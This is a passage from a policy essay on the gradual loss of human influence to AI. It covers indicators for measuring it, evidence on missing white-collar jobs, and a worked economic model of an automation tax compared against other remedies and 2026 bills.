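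The study does touch on the slower problem of people who stop checking useful agents. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for this drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. These records are easy to obtain and would suit an institution that watched the whole economy.

### Measuring who decides

Kulveit and colleagues list possible measures of human influence, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

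Governments hold some of the necessary data. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the US federal data collections that bear on AI at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey that measures how workers are adopting generative AI. But the jobs that new technologies create can be hard to capture in official labour statistics, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*.

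Companies hold the more detailed records. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, mentions datasets from Anthropic, Microsoft and the business payment card provider Ramp. These show where people use AI, whereas earlier research mostly estimated where they could use it. However, the companies decide what to publish and could stop publishing it.

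| Indicator | What exists in 2026 | Who holds it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | The split of income between labour and capital; the share of companies using AI | National statistical offices | A separate figure for AI, whose earnings mostly count as income from capital |
| Major decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys of workers; records of AI use by task | Researchers; AI companies | A count of decisions, and a definition of "major" |
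| Unsupervised AI spending | Payment records, including what businesses pay for AI | Banks and card companies | A mark on payments that an AI agent chose to make |
| Complexity of legislation | The full text of laws, which anyone can analyse | Parliaments; researchers | A way to tell AI's effect from other causes |

Legislation is the easiest of the four to measure, but changes in it are the hardest to interpret because laws were growing longer well before AI could draft them. Spending looks more promising. Payment companies could mark purchases by AI agents, much as American banks already report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Somebody would have to decide which purchases count as unsupervised, since a manager who gives an agent $50,000 a month to spend has approved the total but not the individual purchases.

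Adoption figures are a poor substitute for any of these. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, points out that such figures do not separate uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may be building things she could never have built alone, or may no longer understand her own product. The essay suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and planting errors to see whether they approve its decisions without checking them. One commenter warned that the planted-error test can miss organisations where staff notice an error but do nothing because they worry about liability.

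### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the kind of report a public body might produce. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). It would have about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more, if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

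The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, that share hardly changed.

This gap could have arisen without any company doing anything wrong. The shortfall is 4.5 percent, so an average company that would have employed 200 office workers now employs 191. It could get there by not replacing a few people who retired or left. None of its staff would have lost a job, and the graduates it would otherwise have hired would not know they had missed out.

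AI is only a possible cause of the shortfall. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on the assumed trend. It would disappear if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019.

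Other evidence is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These findings fit the report's account of missing entry-level jobs.

Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on employment. In occupations that use AI heavily, they found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. The decline was steepest among service workers, and there was no significant effect on top earners. AI may be holding down pay as well as hiring. But low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may have little to do with AI.

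A permanent institution could investigate these disagreements, but it would need to be independent. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A report that names AI as a possible cause of missing jobs is unflattering to those partners, but an institution that relied on AI companies for money or data would still be in a weak position if they disliked its findings. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable step towards independent monitoring.

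The institution would also have to track the supply of trained people, because better job figures would not show whether people could take the work back. A profession of 100,000 that loses 3,000 members a year and trains 2,000 still has 90,000 after ten years. It can look healthy long after it has stopped replacing the members it loses, and by then some of the people who could have taught the next generation have retired.

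### Would knowing be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of the usual proposals against a gradual loss of human influence. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that it helps much to make people working with AI more productive. Businesses already have huge incentives to do that, and it may also speed up the arrival of AI that replaces them. He expects models that people run locally to struggle against those of the big companies. Redistributing wealth and protecting democracy seem good to him, but he thinks work on them now would achieve less than his three alternatives, which he describes as quick guesses:

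- *Mandatory interoperability.* AI companies would have to let outsiders retrain their models, with safeguards against misuse such as making biological weapons. Many firms could then compete to offer versions that serve the user faithfully.
- *AI representatives.* Each person would have a capable AI adviser that pursued that person's interests. It might warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that they were losing control of a government.
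- *Public awareness.* Transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do and frequent releases of new models would help people bargain while they still have power.

A public body that monitored the automated economy would mainly raise awareness. Greenblatt himself suspects that AI will advance too quickly for awareness to help as much as it otherwise would.

A reply in the comments compares the problem to climate change. Scientists agree about the danger and have described it in detail, yet governments have not done enough. Political systems are slow, captured by short-term interests, and bad at passing unpopular measures. AI could make this worse by giving interested parties better tools to influence public opinion.

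Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests how a government could know about a slow danger and still neglect it. Each visible crisis takes money and skilled analysts away from long-term work, until the institution can no longer do it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Standard remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These dates come from the model's assumptions rather than observed institutions, so they are not a forecast. The paper is more useful for its practical advice, which is to give institutions that work on prevention constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change, so that the next emergency does not consume them.

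Knowing about a harm has sometimes been enough to prompt action. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Fairly few companies made those chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly everyone, and giving up fossil fuels costs far more. Automation is more like carbon dioxide, because almost every employer takes part and the main substitute for AI is a person, who costs more. A lender that reads about the missing jobs still saves money by not hiring, and economists have shown formally that firms can foresee the damage and automate too much anyway.

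AI representatives are meant to turn knowledge into action, but commenters on Greenblatt's post doubted that they would. Until AI is very capable, a skilled legal department will get more out of it than an ordinary person can. By the time the user's skill no longer matters, many people may already have lost their bargaining power. One commenter asked what a representative could do for a worker who is worse than robots at everything and has nothing left to offer. Another pointed out that a government might run tens of thousands of stronger systems against each citizen's one. A third replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that rival factions might each have reasons to defend such a scheme.

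A government is more likely to act on what it learns if it decides in advance what it will do. Within weeks of the flash crash, before they fully understood it, US regulators introduced a rule that paused trading in certain large stocks if the price moved 10 percent in five minutes. A similar rule could respond to a slow loss of skill. For example, it could automatically require lenders to train and employ more loan officers if fewer qualified than retired for three years in a row. Lenders would lobby to change the rule as that threshold approached, and they might well succeed. The EU's human oversight requirements had a fixed starting date, but legislators postponed it a week beforehand.

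## A tax on automation as a comparison

An automation tax is a charge on each task that an employer moves from a person to a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include one among their six measures against the AI race. The tax is a useful comparison because it directly affects an employer's incentive to replace people, and because economists have calculated how large it would have to be in a simplified market.

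Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) conclude in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing companies would keep automating even if they could all see that it was destroying their own sales. Workers are also customers, so replacing them reduces spending. But the company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies.

### Ten firms with the same customers

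Suppose a person costs $1 per task and AI costs 30 cents, so automating a task saves *s* = 70 cents. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay from new work or benefits. Each automated task then leaves a worker with 70 cents less income, which reduces the firms' combined sales by *ℓ* = 35 cents. If *N* = 10 firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task loses 3.5 cents in sales and its nine rivals lose the other 31.5 cents.

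Some tasks are harder to automate than others. A firm starts with the easiest, so the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises as it automates more. That cost is *kα*, where *α* is the share of tasks the firm has already automated. If *k* is $1, a firm that has automated half its tasks must spend 50 cents to fit AI into the next one.

Each firm keeps automating until the integration cost uses up what it gains from one more task, which is the saving minus its own lost sales. It therefore stops when *kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, or

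*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = 66.5 percent.

If the ten firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* = 35 percent.

The model's formulas also give each firm's profit. The table shows how it changes compared with a market in which nobody automates, in cents for each task the firm performs:

| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
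| Firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −3.8 |
| Firm automates 66.5% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

A firm earns more by automating 66.5 percent of its tasks, whatever its rivals do. Trust therefore doesn't help, though it can in some races between developers or states. When all ten firms follow their own interest, they lose four-fifths of the profit that automation could have brought them. Workers' combined income, including what displaced workers recover, falls to about three-quarters of its original level if firms automate 35 percent of tasks, and to just over half if they automate 66.5 percent.

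The excess depends on how many firms share the market. A monopolist would automate only 35 percent because it would bear all the lost sales. Two firms would automate 52.5 percent, and a very large number of firms would approach 70 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries that use very capable AI, and less severe where one firm dominates. They suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

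### Why other economic remedies fall short

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, whether or not they have lost a job. Firms sell more, but a firm that automates one more task still saves 70 cents and loses 3.5 cents in sales, so it makes the same choice as before. The extra sales may attract new firms. Each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales and automate slightly more.

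A tax on capital income also leaves a firm's choice of how much to automate unchanged. If the government takes 30 percent of profits, the most profitable level of automation is still the most profitable after tax. A robot tax, which people often confuse with a capital income tax, is a charge on each machine or automated task, so it makes further automation less attractive.

Giving workers shares in their company helps a little, because they spend part of the profits on the industry's products. But even if the ten firms gave workers all their profits, automation would fall only from 66.5 to 63.6 percent. No firm would volunteer to do this, since its own sales would rise by only 5 cents for each dollar it gave away.

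Retraining narrows the gap in a different way. If displaced workers recovered 75 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, each automated task would cost the firms only 12.5 cents in sales. The best level of automation for the firms together would rise to 57.5 percent, and the level they choose would rise slightly, to almost 69 percent. The gap would close only if workers recovered all their pay. Retraining thus makes automation less harmful to sales without reducing it, so it does little to address concerns about who makes the decisions.

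Voluntary agreements fail because each member gains by leaving. If all ten firms agreed to automate only 35 percent of their work, a firm that secretly returned to 66.5 percent would raise its gain from 6.1 to 11.1 cents per task. Rivals cannot easily see how much of its work a firm has automated, and layoffs are hard to reverse, so retaliation may come too late.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with the employer, much like the AI representatives Greenblatt recommends. The agent might win its user severance pay, but rival firms, which have no part in the negotiation, bear nine-tenths of the lost sales.

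### A charge of 31.5 cents

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap fully. This is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, under which whoever makes a choice pays for the harm it does to others. Each firm already bears 3.5 cents of the lost sales, so the tax should cover the other 31.5 cents, or *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). The tax reduces the gain from automating one more task by that amount, so it is in each firm's own interest to stop at 35 percent.

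A government doesn't need to get the rate exactly right. A tax half the size would leave automation at about 51 percent but still recover three-quarters of the lost profit, because automating the last few excess tasks reduces profit the most.

The tax collects about 11 cents for each task a firm performs, including those it has not automated. If the government keeps the money, each firm ends up 4.9 cents worse off than if nobody had automated. Without the tax, it ends up 1.2 cents better off. Firms would therefore have reason to oppose the tax, even though it ends a race that hurts them. Returning the revenue in equal payments to each firm would gain their support but give displaced workers nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend it on income support and retraining, which would reduce the lost sales and so allow a lower tax later.

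### The other remedies in the same model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not discuss the remedies in the risk overviews, so the comparison below is an extension of their model, not a result from their paper. It shows how much each remedy changes the gain from automating one more task when AI costs 30 cents and when it costs 10 cents.

| Measure | Tasks automated if AI costs 30 cents | Tasks automated if AI costs 10 cents |
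|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| Automation tax of 31.5 cents | 35% | 55% |
| Five-minute human review, costing 31 cents | 35% | 55% |
| 30-second human review, costing 3 cents | 63% | 83% |
| Liability with expected damages of 3.6 cents | 63% | 83% |
| Public developer that sells AI at cost | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| Half of all tasks reserved for people | 50% | 50% |

A human review rule works like a tax that employers pay in wages. If an employee needed 16 minutes to make a decision from scratch, a five-minute check costs about 31 percent of the original wage, which is almost exactly the right tax. If the employer cuts the check to 30 seconds, the rule loses nearly all its effect.

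Liability raises the cost of automating a task by the damages a firm expects to pay. Suppose each automated task causes an average of 20 cents of harm to outsiders, and the firm has an 18 percent chance of paying, as in the earlier example of removed checks. Its expected damages are then 3.6 cents per task. Even if it were certain to pay, it would automate 46.5 percent of its tasks. The damages do not include rivals' lost sales, because a company cannot sue a rival for laying off the company's customers.

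Safety rules for developers could either reduce or increase automation. If they made AI 5 cents more expensive, automation would fall from 66.5 to 61.5 percent. But if they also made AI reliable enough to cut integration costs by a fifth, automation would rise to about 77 percent.

If a single public developer sold AI at cost, the ten firms would automate as much as before. A developer without competitors could instead charge 31.5 cents above cost for each task, which would have the same effect on its customers as the tax. If AI costs 30 cents per task to supply, a monopoly that wanted only profit would charge about 33 cents above cost and slow automation slightly more than the tax does. A public developer instructed to spread the benefits of AI widely would probably keep prices low, which would encourage automation.

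International agreements matter because the best tax depends on whose losses a government counts. If five of the ten firms are abroad and a government counts only the profits of its own five, its best tax is 14 cents, which would leave its firms automating 52.5 percent of their tasks. A government would need data from a public body that monitors the automated economy to collect the tax, but monitoring alone would not change any firm's gain from automating.

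Reserving tasks for people is the only measure in the table whose effect stays the same as AI gets cheaper, but the incentive to break the rule grows, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect of a stopgap. At 50 percent automation, a firm gains 16.5 cents by illegally automating one more task if AI costs 30 cents, and 36.5 cents if AI costs 10 cents.

### Sales are not control

When AI costs 10 cents, the jointly best level of automation also rises to 55 percent, so the tax of 31.5 cents still corrects for lost sales. But people have handed over another fifth of the work. To keep automation at 35 percent, the government would have to raise the tax to 51.5 cents, and the model includes no reason to do so.

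The model bases the tax on lost demand, but people can lose control even when demand doesn't fall. If every displaced worker found equally well-paid work, *ℓ* and the correct tax would both be zero, and firms would automate 70 percent of their tasks. In Critch and Russell's production web, where workers receive generous severance pay, a tax based on lost sales might be close to zero while people were losing control of the economy.

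A government could add a second charge for the loss of skill, but nobody knows how to set it. The harm may also grow unevenly. If a country loses the ability to train loan officers only once 600 of a thousand firms stop employing them, as in the earlier example, a flat charge per task would be too high at first and too low near that point.

Ministries and armies fit the model poorly because they do not compete for customers. If a ministry paid the tax, the money would only move from one part of the government to another.

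The evidence for the effect is also thin. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability and do not claim there is a crisis. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough. Falling profits in an industry that is laying off large numbers of people would be the sign of the effect, since cheaper production normally raises profits. The evidence on jobs in 2026 is too mixed to show whether the effect is occurring.

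The model has identical firms, one industry and one period, and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If owners spend some of their profits there, the gap narrows but usually remains. Falling wages also narrow the gap, but close it only when a worker costs little more than the machine.

The gap widens if AI produces more than a worker as well as costing less. Each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them do this, none gains market share. A tax of 31.5 cents is then too low even to correct for lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure leaves out the benefit to consumers, who can buy more for the same money.

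### Smaller and temporary taxes

Earlier research mostly asked whether a robot tax could reduce inequality, and it supports smaller or temporary taxes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, found that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer move to other occupations, are still in the labour force, and that the best tax is zero once they retire. That makes sense if the aim is to protect those workers' incomes. A tax meant to preserve skills would have to continue after that, because a country loses its easiest way to take a job back from machines when the last people who know how to do it retire.

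In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning also expect that the best tax on robots may shrink as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. They put the tax at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. A tax on value is not directly comparable with a charge per task, but 3.7 percent of AI that costs 30 cents would be only about 1 cent.

Other economists disagree about the timing. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Thümmel favours subsidising robots while they are new and taxing them once they become cheap and inequality widens. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) argues that a tax becomes justified when office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs.

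Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, respond to this uncertainty with a tax rate that changes automatically. They calculate that a fixed tax does well if AI mainly replaces workers but causes large losses if AI mainly makes them more productive. They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when real wages rise, with an independent labour-market body setting the rate. This is a sensible way to protect wages, but if pay were rising, the government would subsidise automation even while people were losing the ability to work without AI.

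### The case against

Opponents of the tax dispute that employers automate too much. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that workers can earn more in a growing economy even if the owners of capital gain faster. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would agree if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs. Firms would then automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this move into better-paid jobs will happen soon, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

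People also disagree about whether the tax system already favours machines. Bill Gates said in August 2026 that it "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). The Tax Foundation replies that companies can deduct the full cost of wages from their taxable profits, but not always the full cost of equipment. Both can be right, because American employers also pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages. A tax of the same size on each automated task would lower automation in the example from 66.5 to about 59 percent, a quarter of the way to the level that suits the firms best.

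A more practical objection is that nobody can say exactly what the government would tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He has the same doubt about tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could estimate automation from payrolls, purchasing records and compulsory reports. That might work for a company that dismisses half its staff. It would work less well for one that doesn't replace people who leave, and hardly at all for a start-up that has used AI from the start and never had employees to displace.

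Self-driving cars are an exception because anyone can see whether a taxi has a driver. Andersen (2026) reports in *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wants Britain to tax self-driving cars before they displace many of England's roughly 417,000 taxi and private-hire drivers. But if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, the tax would also slow an improvement in road safety.

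A tax can also drive automation abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like the carbon charges some governments plan or use. Customs officials can weigh a shipment of steel and estimate its emissions, but they would find it much harder to tell how many of the decisions behind an imported insurance policy were made by people.

### Bills and taxes by late 2026

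Most proposals to tax AI do not tax the employer that automates. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists only four options that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a tax on layoffs, and a surcharge for displaced workers. Most of the others tax data centres, chips, data or AI companies. They can raise money to replace lost taxes on wages, which matters because about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. But they affect the decision to automate only if they make AI noticeably more expensive to use.

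The American bill closest to an automation tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, and the rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5 percent. The revenue would fund new jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Casar says one goal is to change employers' incentives, since the government taxes wages but not AI.

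The starting rates are far too low to close the gap in the model. If AI companies passed on the whole tax, a 3 percent rate would add 0.9 cents to a 30-cent task, and firms would still automate 65.6 percent of their tasks. Closing the gap would take a tax of 105 percent. A percentage tax also adds less per task as AI gets cheaper. At a price of 10 cents, the 3 percent rate would add only 0.3 cents.

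Under one clause in the bill, a company that uses an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The clause would discourage companies from switching to downloaded models to avoid the tax, but officials would have to establish why a company's payroll had shrunk.

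Two Senate bills concentrate on sharing the proceeds. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes both:

- *Mark Kelly's bill* would tax large technology companies on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. In the model, the tax on AI use would discourage automation and the tax on profits would not. The benefits would reduce the damage to sales for half a year.
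- *Bernie Sanders's bill* would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and give the government half of each company. Since the tax would not depend on how much anyone automates afterwards, it would leave employers' incentives almost unchanged.

Neither Senate bill had a co-sponsor in September, and all three bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. OpenAI suggested in April 2026 that governments explore taxes on automated labour, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a token tax. The British Treasury is reportedly examining an AI tax, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *AI Tax* (2026).

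Governments have enacted little that resembles the tax in the model. The European Parliament left a robot tax out of its proposed robotics rules in 2017, according to Stan's *How Bill Gates uses AI* (2026). South Korea's policy of the same period, often called the first robot tax, concerned a tax credit for investment in automation, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reducing such a credit cuts a subsidy and is easier to administer than a new tax, because companies already declare the investment when they claim the credit.

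More recent measures mostly charge for infrastructure. Chicago taxes cloud computing and Virginia charges for the electricity that data centres use, according to *抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案* (方, 2026). A federal law that President Trump signed on 3 December makes large data centres pay the grid costs that regulators assign to them, according to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes).

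Such charges may protect other electricity customers, but they barely affect a deployer. The six chips could decide 100,000 loans a day using roughly $20 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that bill would add 0.02 cents to each decision, while a proper human check costs $2.50.
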